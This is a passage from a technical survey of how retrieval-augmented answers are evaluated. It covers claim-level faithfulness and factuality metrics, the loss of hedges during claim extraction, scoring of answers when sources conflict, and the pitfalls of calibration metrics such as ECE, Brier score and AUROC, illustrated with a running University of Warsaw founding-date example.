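Source faithfulness is the sum of the left column, about 93%. This isn't directly comparable with a FACTS score. The average answer had 12 claims, and if unsupported claims occurred independently, only about 41% of answers that long would have none.

RAGChecker counts every claim in the bottom row as incorrect, but a claim may be missing from the reference answer because the reference is shorter. The 32.4% therefore includes both errors copied from the passages, such as "1826", and true details that the reference omits.

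Ru and colleagues also had people compare 280 pairs of answers. RAGChecker's overall score correlated at 0.62 with their preferences, compared with 0.48 for the best competing metric and 0.70 between two annotators. This supports using RAGChecker to rank systems, but it doesn't test whether the individual support labels are right.

### Claims that are true but unsupported

RAGChecker calls the 1.4% of claims in the top right cell "self-knowledge" and counts a lower share as better, because a RAG system is supposed to rely on its sources. Fadeeva and colleagues disagree, arguing that a claim should count as a hallucination only if it is false. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, reports both faithfulness and factuality by dividing claims into grounded, verified but ungrounded, unverified, and hallucinated.

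Fadeeva and colleagues' method, FRANQ, estimates the probability that a claim is true, and does so differently for supported and unsupported claims:

FRANQ = F × A + (1 − F) × B

AlignScore estimates F, the probability that the passages support the claim. A is the estimated probability that the claim is true if the passages support it, and B is the same estimate if they don't. For long answers, A starts from the probability that the model gave the claim's words with the passages in its prompt. B starts from the probability of the same words without the passages, so it reflects parametric knowledge. (For short answers, both A and B come from the agreement between repeated answers.) A calibration step then converts these raw values into probabilities that the claim is true, using separate sets of labelled claims for A and B.

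The claim "established on 19 November 1816" has little support in the passages, so F might be 0.2 (the numbers here are invented). If A is 0.9 and the model can produce the date reliably enough without the passages for B to be 0.8, FRANQ gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82. A check against the passages alone would have rejected this true claim.

But "established in 1826" repeats passage C, so its F might be 0.9, and with A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 it also scores 0.82. To handle false sources, Fadeeva and colleagues tried replacing A with the probability without passages, which lowers the score for 1826 to 0.10. This works only if the model already knows the right date, and it would also give low scores to correct claims that are in the passages but new to the model.

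The dataset for long answers was built from 76 questions. An existing set of questions that had produced many hallucinations supplied 44, and GPT-4 wrote the other 32, all technical "how-to" questions. Each question came with three Wikipedia passages, and four small open models answered it. For Llama 3B, 91.0% of the claims were true but the passages supported only 37.3%, so more than half of all claims must have been true but unsupported. That share is partly due to the prompt, which told the models to draw equally on the passages and their own knowledge.

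The main test measured how well each method picked out false claims, using PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. For Llama 3B, a random ranking would score about 0.06, the share of checkable claims that were false. FRANQ scored 0.140, compared with 0.124 for the best other method and 0.075 for AlignScore alone. But for Llama 8B, the same version of FRANQ scored 0.081, below the 0.102 of a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about each word. On short questions, FRANQ had the best average for all four models tested, though for Llama 3B it led by only 0.631 to 0.629.

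The evidence for the idea behind the method is stronger than the evidence that the method outperforms others. Among unsupported claims from Llama 3B, the probability without passages had an AUROC of 0.667 for separating true claims from false ones, while AlignScore's 0.477 was no better than guessing. How well a claim matches the passages is therefore little help in judging whether it is true when the passages don't support it.

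Label errors limit all of these results. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims first, and people then rechecked those it had called false or unverifiable. They did not systematically recheck the "true" labels, and about 10% of those in a small sample were wrong. If that rate holds for the whole set, it contains more claims wrongly labelled true than claims labelled false.

### What happens to hedges

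Extraction can remove the hedges that a test of expressed certainty needs to measure. If an extractor turns "probably 1816" into "1816", the cautious and the confident answer get the same score. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get the same seven right. One states every answer flatly, and the other adds "probably" only to its three wrong answers. Both have a precision of 0.7, though the second is far more useful to a reader.

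Dropping the hedge also changes the claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires an extracted claim to be true whenever the original text is true. Shortening "probably 1816" to "1816" fails this test, because 1816 can be the probable date on the evidence and still be wrong. The problem is worse when an answer reports a disagreement. From "two sources give 1816, but one gives 1826", a crude extractor could produce the claim "established in 1826", and an accurate description of the passages would then be scored as an error. *AgenticFinBench* guards against this by checking each refuted claim again alongside the full response and withdrawing the refutation if the evidence doesn't contradict what the response asserted.

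Some evaluators keep the original wording of claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) prompts the model to copy claims exactly as written when extracting them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a rubric in which words such as "likely" and "often" determine what the evidence must show, so a few counterexamples don't refute a claim about what often happens.

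This works well for general claims but not for a single date. It is hard to say what would make "the university was possibly established in 1816" false. If "possibly" means that at least one passage gives the date, "possibly 1826" is also correct, and a system could raise its score by adding "possibly" to everything. If "probably" means more likely than not, whether the claim is correct depends on whose information is used. Of the three passages that give a date, two give 1816, so "probably 1816" is reasonable for someone who has only those passages. If the search had returned only passage C, "probably 1826" would be just as reasonable, even though an evaluator who knows the history would call it wrong.

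Direct measurements of how much lost hedges change factuality scores are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns AI agents that condense their notes into long-term memory. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that this process strips hedges from claims across extraction models. Factuality pipelines have a similar extraction step but use different prompts, so they may lose hedges at a different rate. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* showed that keeping hedges is also risky, because some automated judges mark correct answers as wrong when they contain one.

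A better solution is to separate the claim from its hedge and keep both. *TriQua* (2026) does something similar for context, extracting a basic fact and attaching qualifiers for details such as time, place and source. Certainty isn't among its listed categories, but an evaluator could add it, using a decisiveness judge like the one in *MetaFaith*. The record for "probably 1816" would then contain the claim "established in 1816", the verdicts "true" and "supported by A and B", and a decisiveness of perhaps 0.7.

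## How answers are scored when sources contradict each other

A record that lists "probably 1816" as true and supported by A and B is accurate, but it has nowhere to record that passage C gives 1826. Most claim-checking metrics have the same gap because they pool the documents. Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore, released in June 2026, to fill it. In one of their examples, an answer makes six claims, each backed by at least one document. FActScore would give the answer a perfect 1.0, even though other documents contradict four of the claims.

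### How often searches return conflicting passages

Such conflicts are common in ordinary web searches. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took 1,510 questions marked as unambiguous in an earlier dataset and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. Annotators read the results one at a time and found conflicting answers for 25% of the questions. For example, a search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

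The 25% probably overstates how often sources contradict each other, because any two different answers counted as a conflict, even if both could be true. Each question also had only one annotator. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, Cohen's kappa for whether there was a conflict was 0.615, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But even if half the conflicts were spurious, a search system would still face a real conflict on about one factual question in eight.

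When annotators had to pick a correct answer, they most often chose the one that appeared in the most results, but at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases.

### Computing ConflictScore

ConflictScore starts like other claim-based metrics, with a language model that splits the answer into claims. The model then compares every claim with every document separately and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document counts as supporting a claim if it backs any part of it. With D⁺ for the number of supporting documents and D⁻ for the number of contradicting ones, the two scores are

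CS-C = claims with both D⁺ > 0 and D⁻ > 0 / all claims

CS-R = mean over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

CS-C is the share of claims that the documents contradict, and CS-R measures how much of the evidence goes against the answer. Lower scores are better for both.

Passages A and B support the flat answer "The University of Warsaw was established in 1816", C contradicts it and D is irrelevant. The answer's only claim is disputed, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 1/(2 + 1) = 0.33. The partial-support rule exists to reward qualified answers such as "Two of the sources found give 1816, but one gives 1826". If the extractor keeps this as a single claim, A, B and C each support part of it and nothing contradicts it, so both scores fall to 0.

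Other answers to the same question get stranger results:

| Answer | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|
| "1816" | 1 | 0.33 |
| "1826" | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Two sources give 1816, but one gives 1826", kept as one claim | 0 | 0 |
| The same answer, split into two claims | 1 | 0.50 |
| "1808", which no passage gives | 0 | 1 |
| "In the first half of the nineteenth century" | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the qualified answer into separate claims gives it a worse CS-R than the flat answer, because Passage C contradicts the claim about 1816 and Passages A and B contradict the claim about 1826. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that statements of the form "A reports X; B reports Y" can count against a report that is balanced as a whole.

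The invented date gets a perfect CS-C because a claim counts as disputed only if at least one document supports it. CS-R does detect the error, so reporting CS-C alone is unwise. The vague answer gets a perfect score on both measures, even though it doesn't tell the reader that the sources disagree.

Neither score measures how much certainty an answer expresses. The labelling prompt tells the model to look for incompatible facts, such as a different date, so "probably 1816" and "definitely 1816" would most likely receive the same labels. ConflictScore can show that an answer ignores a disagreement, but not whether a hedge is as strong as the disagreement warrants.

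### Testing the labels on ConflictBench

The scores depend on labels for whether sources conflict. Liu and colleagues tested how well models assign these labels using ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 items from existing datasets. Each item gives the model a claim and several documents, and the model decides whether the documents conflict over the claim. The conflicts come from planted falsehoods, different people or places with the same name, and contentious questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an overall F1 of 0.939, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.901. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had F1 scores of 0.933 and 0.937.

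These figures are high partly because many of the items are easy. Of the 1,013 items without a conflict, 934 pair one supporting document with two random documents retrieved for other questions, which a model can hardly mistake for contradictions. The other 79 contain real web pages about contentious questions and are more like search results in practice. On these, Gemini's accuracy was 84% and Claude Haiku's was 71%.

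Faulty labels, by contrast, can lower the scores. The researchers checked 50 of Gemini's errors, about a third of the total, and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the source datasets. If the same share holds for the rest, Gemini's true accuracy would be about 97% instead of 93%. However, they checked only the errors, and some answers marked correct may have matched wrong labels.

Another 11 errors involved documents that contradict themselves, such as a page that first suggests cats can read human emotions and later denies it. ConflictScore allows only one label per document, so it has no good way to record this. The remaining errors were faulty inferences (6) and mix-ups between people or things (5).

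Comparing every claim with every passage is also slow. Checking 12 claims against 10 passages takes 120 labels, and the ConflictBench run with Claude Haiku took about six hours.

### Asking models to be balanced

Liu and colleagues then used ConflictScore to test whether models acknowledge conflicts when told to. They took 100 contentious questions with conflicting web pages and had three models write a short report on the main subject of each. One prompt only asked for a report, another asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and the most detailed one gave rules for hedging, attribution and mentioning disagreements.

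The instructions barely changed the scores. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C went from 0.513 with the plain prompt to 0.504 and then 0.502 with the most detailed one. Qwen3-32B scored worse with the detailed rules, at 0.558 compared with 0.539. This may be because models ignore disagreements whatever the prompt. It may also be because the detailed prompt tells models to attribute statements to their sources, and the metric penalises attributed statements when the extractor splits them.

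Results from other benchmarks favour the second explanation. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, built NatConfQA from fact-checking datasets about climate and health, with 269 questions whose sources conflict and 408 whose sources don't. Annotators marked which pairs of answers are incompatible. Warming of 0.45 °C and warming of 0.8 °C can't both be the effect of greenhouse gases, for example, whereas dogs, cats and ferrets can all catch the COVID-19 virus. The main score is recall:

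recall = conflicting pairs that the response presents as conflicting / all conflicting pairs

With a plain prompt, recall ranged from 37.8% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for o3. Telling the models to point out conflicts raised recall for all eight tested, by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for questions that mixed compatible and incompatible answers, where average recall rose only from 46.0% to 53.3%.

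The instruction also lowered the quality of answers to questions without conflicts, by up to 5.5 points for the four models tested. An older benchmark, *WikiContradict* by Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), shows a more extreme version of this problem. When asked to look for contradictions in pairs of passages that the researchers had made consistent, GPT-4 found none in only 44% of cases and made up a conflict in the rest.

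*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from instructions in 309 cases based on company search logs. Overall, the 13 models recognised between 18.5% (GPT-4.1) and 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) of the conflicts. All 13 did better on cases whose prompts said how to handle conflicting sources, but the cases without such instructions were different ones, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, it would be odd if instructions helped these models so consistently but did almost nothing for GPT-5.4-Mini.

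NatConfQA also examines 80 faulty responses. Instead of reporting the conflict, 42% gave just one of the answers, 17% merged the answers into something more general, for example by averaging numbers, and 13% invented information to reconcile the sources. "In the first half of the nineteenth century" would belong with the merged answers, which NatConfQA counts as errors, even though ConflictScore gives it a perfect score of 0.

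### Feeding the conflicts back to the model

A model can also use ConflictScore to revise its own answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Each model answered from ten Google results, checked its answer for conflicts and then answered again with the conflicting evidence pointed out. In a control condition, the model answered once with a general warning about contradictions.

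| Model | Plain accuracy | With a warning | After feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 (2.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 (3.9%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 (3.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 (1.6%) |

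The last two columns cover only the questions on which the model found a conflict. The accompanying text puts the harm rates below 3%, but two of the four models exceeded that. Even a low rate can produce many errors when most of the original answers are right, and GPT-4.1 mini made one right answer wrong for every two wrong answers it corrected.

Accuracy improved for every model, but the control doesn't isolate the effect of ConflictScore. In the feedback condition, the model also got a second attempt and an instruction to consider which sources were reliable, which may explain some of the gain. The model only chose between two options, so the experiment doesn't measure how it would word its uncertainty.

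One of the spoiled answers shows the danger of treating all sources alike. A model first said, correctly, that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several pages said that chewing was illegal too. Asking gpt-oss-20b to rate the pages' trustworthiness before answering raised its accuracy by only 0.16 points, about one question. Models may be poor at using such information. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that, in artificial conflicts between text, numbers and forecasts, models relied on recency more consistently than on explicit statements about reliability.

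### Matching the response to the type of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right response depends on why the sources disagree, whereas ConflictScore treats every unacknowledged disagreement as a fault. Their dataset from Google, CONFLICTS, contains 458 queries with an average of nine search results each. Two experts independently assigned each query to one of five conflict types and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. A language model judges whether an answer handles the conflict as its type requires, and its judgments matched people's on 89 of 100 answers.

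The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, responded as desired when given a plain prompt and when told the correct conflict type. Cattan and colleagues report one combined result for outdated information and misinformation.

| Type | Queries | Desired response | Plain prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without raising doubts | 78.4% | 90.1% |
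| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the different views neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest information; mentioning older figures is optional | 74.2% (combined) | 80.3% (combined) |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source | 74.2% (combined) | 80.3% (combined) |

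Gemini did worst on contested topics, where it often gave only one view or clearly favoured one. But when sources agreed, or differed only because some were old, many of its failures came from needless hedging, which a benchmark that only rewards hedging would miss.

The benchmarks score answers to the Warsaw question differently. Passage C is false, so under the CONFLICTS rules the best answer is just "1816", and mentioning 1826 as a possible date would count as a mistake. ConflictScore gives "1816" alone the worst possible CS-C. *WikiContradict* requires a correct answer to give both dates, say that they conflict and not prefer either, so "1816" alone would be partially correct.

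Hou and colleagues use this rule because they treat the two passages in each pair as equally credible. Their 253 questions come from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. In a test of five models on 48 questions, 2% to 10% of answers were fully correct with a plain prompt, and 10% to 44% were fully correct when the prompt mentioned possible conflicts. Some contradictions are implicit and require arithmetic to find, as when one passage gives the number of survivors of the *Lusitania* and the other gives only the number aboard and the number who died. The best model, Llama 3 70B, handled 60% of the explicit conflicts but only 18% of the implicit ones. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the rule is still sensible for sources of equal standing.

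A system that follows the CONFLICTS rules has to work out the type for itself, which is still difficult. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested newer models on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type correctly 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with no type, with a type it had predicted itself, or with the correct type, and used two different judges:

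| Judge | No type given | Predicted type | Correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

Giving the model the correct type raised its scores from both judges, but giving it predicted types raised only the older judge's scores. The overall level of the scores is also uncertain. For the same model with no type given, Cattan and colleagues had reported 65.7%, more than 20 points below the score Khatri and colleagues reported. Khatri and colleagues attribute the difference to their judge being more generous. Their main judge agreed with the human verdict on 92% of a sample of 100 answers, but about 90% of those answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

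Five queries are too few to test how models handle misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries whose sources agreed and rewrote one search result for each to give a plausible wrong answer, much like passage C. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these sets as misinformation and 28% as having no conflict. Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 cheaper classifiers that return a probability for each type. Most of these chose "misinformation" less often than Gemini, but they usually gave it a higher probability when a false source was present than when there wasn't one. Their probabilities therefore reflected some doubt even when the chosen label didn't.

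### From disagreement to a degree of doubt

Once a system has noticed a conflict, it still has to decide how much doubt to express. *EvidentialRAG* offers a way to calculate this. It divides each passage's support between the possible answers and an uncommitted remainder. Suppose passage A puts 0.8 on 1816, passage C puts 0.8 on 1826, and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The conflict between them is

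K = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The classical rule for combining such evidence discards the conflict, K, and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.44 for each date and 0.11 uncommitted. *EvidentialRAG* can instead count all of K as uncertainty. Adding this 0.64 to the 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 that both passages leave uncommitted gives a total uncertainty of 0.68. Depending on the final uncertainty, the system answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, its calibration error was 0.122, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. ConflictScore has no comparable figure because it does not assign confidence levels.

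When models choose their own words, they seem to be worse at expressing suitable uncertainty about a conflict than at noticing it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting information about a user's preferences, and scored recognition of the conflict separately from the confidence of the response. The models did better on recognition, and often described the conflict correctly but then made a recommendation without expressing the doubt it called for or asking the question that could have resolved it.

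## How calibration scores work and what they hide

EvidentialRAG's calibration error of 0.122 is a single number for a whole set of answers. A system can have a lower error, even zero, with confidence figures that don't help a reader judge which answers to trust.

### Four scores for two systems

Suppose a system gives N answers. Answer i has a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1, and an outcome yᵢ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. If bin b holds n_b answers with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b, then

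ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome over the individual answers:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. With c⁺ for the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and c⁻ for that of a randomly chosen wrong one,

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

An overconfidence index counts the errors most likely to mislead, which are wrong answers stated above some threshold t, such as 0.8:

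OI(t) = (wrong answers with confidence above t) / N

The denominator here is all answers. Dividing by only the wrong answers, or only the confident ones, usually gives a much larger figure, so readers have to check which denominator a paper uses.

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. System A gives 80 answers at 95% confidence and gets 72 of them right. It gives the other 20 at 50% confidence and gets 4 right, for a total of 76. System B also gets 76 right, but it gives every answer at 76% confidence.

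| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.124 | 0.182 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence index above 0.8 (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 |

System A's ECE is 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.20 − 0.50| = 0.10. Pairing each of its 76 right answers with each of its 24 wrong answers gives 1,824 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,152 pairs and ties in 640. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,152 + 320) / 1,824 = 0.81.

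System B scores better on ECE, but System A is far more useful. Someone with time to check 20 answers would find 16 of A's 24 errors by checking the ones it marked 50%. They would find about five by checking 20 of B's. B also scores better on the overconfidence index, but only because its 76% confidence falls just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, B's index would be 0.24 and A's would still be 0.08.

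The flaw is well known. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats the criticism that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because trivial predictions can minimise it as well as the true probabilities can. The Brier score is proper, and a classic decomposition from weather forecasting shows why it ranks the two systems correctly:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the bins. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin lies from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. System A's score is 0.020 − 0.078 + 0.182 = 0.124. System B's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is 0.182.

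Real confidence signals show the same trade-off. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen models without retrieval and compared recalibrated verbal confidence with the agreement among ten repeated answers. On 842 questions, verbal confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and the recalibrated verbal confidence stayed close to that rate, rather like System B's.

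Attempts to improve calibration can lower ECE without improving AUROC. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that temperature scaling, a standard correction, lowered ECE mostly by reducing confidence on all questions alike, while AUROC stayed poor. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise.

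AUROC also has a weakness, since anything that separates right from wrong answers will raise it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) multiplied together the confidence that an agent stated at each step of a simulated household task. This product predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96 across three prompts. Matsnev then tested one divided by the number of steps, without using stated confidence, and it scored 0.96 to 0.99 because failed attempts were longer. A RAG benchmark could make a similar check by comparing stated confidence with a predictor that doesn't use it, such as the number of passages that give the same answer.

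### An upper limit on overconfidence

Readers can check a reported ECE against the error rate. Take only the overconfident bins, where confidence exceeds accuracy, and call their contribution to ECE the overconfident part. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so in each of these bins

conf_b − acc_b ≤ 1 − acc_b

The right-hand side is the bin's error rate. Weighting each bin by its share of the answers and adding them up gives

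overconfident part of ECE ≤ error rate

System A's ECE of 0.10 is entirely overconfidence and is below its error rate of 0.24. If a paper reports 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.12, however, the 5% error rate limits overconfidence to at most 0.05 of that ECE. At least 0.07 must be underconfidence, so a summary that calls the system overconfident misidentifies its main problem.

The same limit applies to the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports verbal confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, accuracy was at most 40% for the model with the smallest gap and at most 22% for the model with the largest. Gaps this wide are possible only on tests the models mostly fail, so they are little evidence of how the models behave on questions they can usually answer.

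### Bins, small samples and round numbers

ECE changes with the choice of bins because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 91% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 99%, of which 45 are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups fall in different bins and ECE is 0.09. The system is wrong more often when it is more confident, and its AUROC is 0.24.

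There is no agreed number of bins. *NOVA* and *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) use 10 in their main tests, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses 15. Ghosh and colleagues report results for both, and the choice affects how their methods compare. With 10 bins, a classifier that read the models' internal activations had nearly the same ECE as verbal confidence (0.034 against 0.033), but with 15 it looked clearly worse (0.050 against 0.037).

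One remedy is to give each bin the same number of answers. SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces bins with a smooth curve and calculates the amount of smoothing from the data. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes SmoothECE as more precise than ECE but otherwise having the same major drawbacks, and proposes a score based on how much the confidence values improve decisions. For verbalised confidence, it is often easier to give each number its own bin, because models use so few different numbers.

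Small samples push ECE upwards. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 20 answers at 80% confidence will get 16 right on average, but in a single test it may get 14 or 18, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. The expected gap is about 0.07 with 20 answers and about 0.014 with 500. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that this bias grows with more bins or fewer answers and can differ between models, so it can also distort a ranking of them. The paper corrects for the bias by simulating the gap that chance alone would produce and subtracting it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often, and notes that the corrected estimate can be slightly negative. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) offers a way to measure the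 bias of different estimators before choosing one.

A large test set doesn't help much if most of the answers have the same confidence. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher. Wang and colleagues found that three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers also clustered at high confidence. If nearly every answer has a confidence of 0.95, ECE is roughly the difference between 0.95 and the accuracy, so it adds almost no information beyond the accuracy.

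A model's stated confidence may have little effect on whether it chooses to answer. Ghosh and colleagues also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

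Bunching also makes it important how ties are treated. *NOVA* prints an AUROC formula with no term for ties, which taken literally would give System B a score of 0 instead of 0.5. Standard software counts each tie as half, but it is still worth reporting how many different values a model used and what share of answers had the most common value.

### When the correctness labels are wrong

All four scores depend on each answer being correctly marked right or wrong. In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues mark an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer after both are normalised. This rule is common for short questions, but it can easily accept wrong or noncommittal answers. If the reference answer is "1816", both "The university was established in 1826, not 1816" and "either 1816 or 1826" would pass.

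Lenient labeling rules make a system look less overconfident than it is. If such a rule marked as correct four of the eight wrong answers System A gave at 95% confidence, that group's accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%, matching the stated confidence. ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0.06 and the overconfidence index from 0.08 to 0.04, even though the system had not changed.

The effect of labelling errors on AUROC depends on whether they are related to confidence. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that unrelated errors pull scores towards 0.5 without favouring any method, while related errors can favour one. For example, several common metrics that compare an answer's wording with a reference tend to mark long answers wrong, and some confidence measures automatically fall as answers get longer. Under those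 metrics, answer length alone looked like a competitive confidence signal, but it came last when language models judged correctness. Some judges' bias against hedged answers could likewise make hedges look better placed than they are.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) found that inaccurate labels do the most harm to the best confidence measures. They had people grade answers from four small models, ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC, and then repeated the ranking with automated labels of varying quality. For one model on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the measure that ranked first with human labels had an average rank of 1.5 with good automated labels and 6.3 with bad ones, so a researcher who relied on the bad labels would have discarded the best measure.

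Few studies would detect this problem. Of 67 papers that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 61 used automated labels, and only 14 of those compared them with human judgments. Researchers could also manipulate results, since *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) showed that choosing a favourable labelling rule could improve a chosen method's rank. That paper uses the average of several language-model judges as its reference. Santilli and colleagues also recommend such judges, provided that researchers check them against human judgments on each new task. The generated tasks described earlier avoid the problem because they have exact answers.

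### Comparing conditions with different accuracy

Tests of RAG systems often compare ECE with and without misleading passages. Suppose a system states 90% confidence whatever it retrieves. It answers 85% of questions correctly with clean passages and 60% with a false passage added. ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.30 because the system does not lower its confidence when its accuracy falls. This rise matters to users, but it does not mean that false passages make the system more confident.

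Models' expressed confidence often varies much less than their accuracy. Yeh and colleagues measured how certain five models sounded in their ordinary answers on three datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 49% to 72%, while average expressed certainty stayed between 78% and 84%. Wang and colleagues compared results on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems after calibration training. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

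The upper limit on overconfidence also changes with accuracy. The overconfident part of ECE can be at most 0.04 at 96% accuracy, but it can reach 0.40 at 60%. Even the Brier score is not comparable across conditions, because its uncertainty term changes with accuracy. A system that always states its exact accuracy as its confidence scores 0.04 when it is right 96% of the time and 0.24 when it is right 60% of the time.

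*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* pairs ECE comparisons with signed differences such as confidence minus accuracy. For RAG, evaluators should also report mean confidence and accuracy separately, so that readers can see which one changed.

### Good and bad evidence in one average

Separate figures for each kind of evidence matter even more when a benchmark mixes them. Imagine 500 questions on which a system always says "80%":

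| Retrieved passages | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All support the right answer | 250 | 235 | 94% | −14 points |
| One contradicts the right answer | 150 | 105 | 70% | +10 points |
| None is relevant | 100 | 60 | 60% | +20 points |
| All questions | 500 | 400 | 80% | 0 |

The overall ECE is 0, even though the system is underconfident when its evidence is good and overconfident when its evidence is bad. The gap within the three groups averages 14 points. The ECE of 0 also depends on the mix of evidence. If a company's search engine returned good passages for only 20% of questions and each of the other two types for 40%, accuracy would be about 71%, and the same system would be overconfident by 9 points.

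The same problem occurs outside retrieval. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations, yet perfectly calibrated when the two are combined. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that confidence match accuracy within each of many groups. Statisticians use the term "grouping loss" for the error that remains within an apparently calibrated score. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found it in image and language classifiers even after recalibration, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found it in language models, with different patterns for well-known and obscure subjects. The 2024 paper also used a decision tree to find groups that nobody had defined in advance. The designers of a RAG benchmark usually know which passages they supplied,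 so the most important groups are already labelled.

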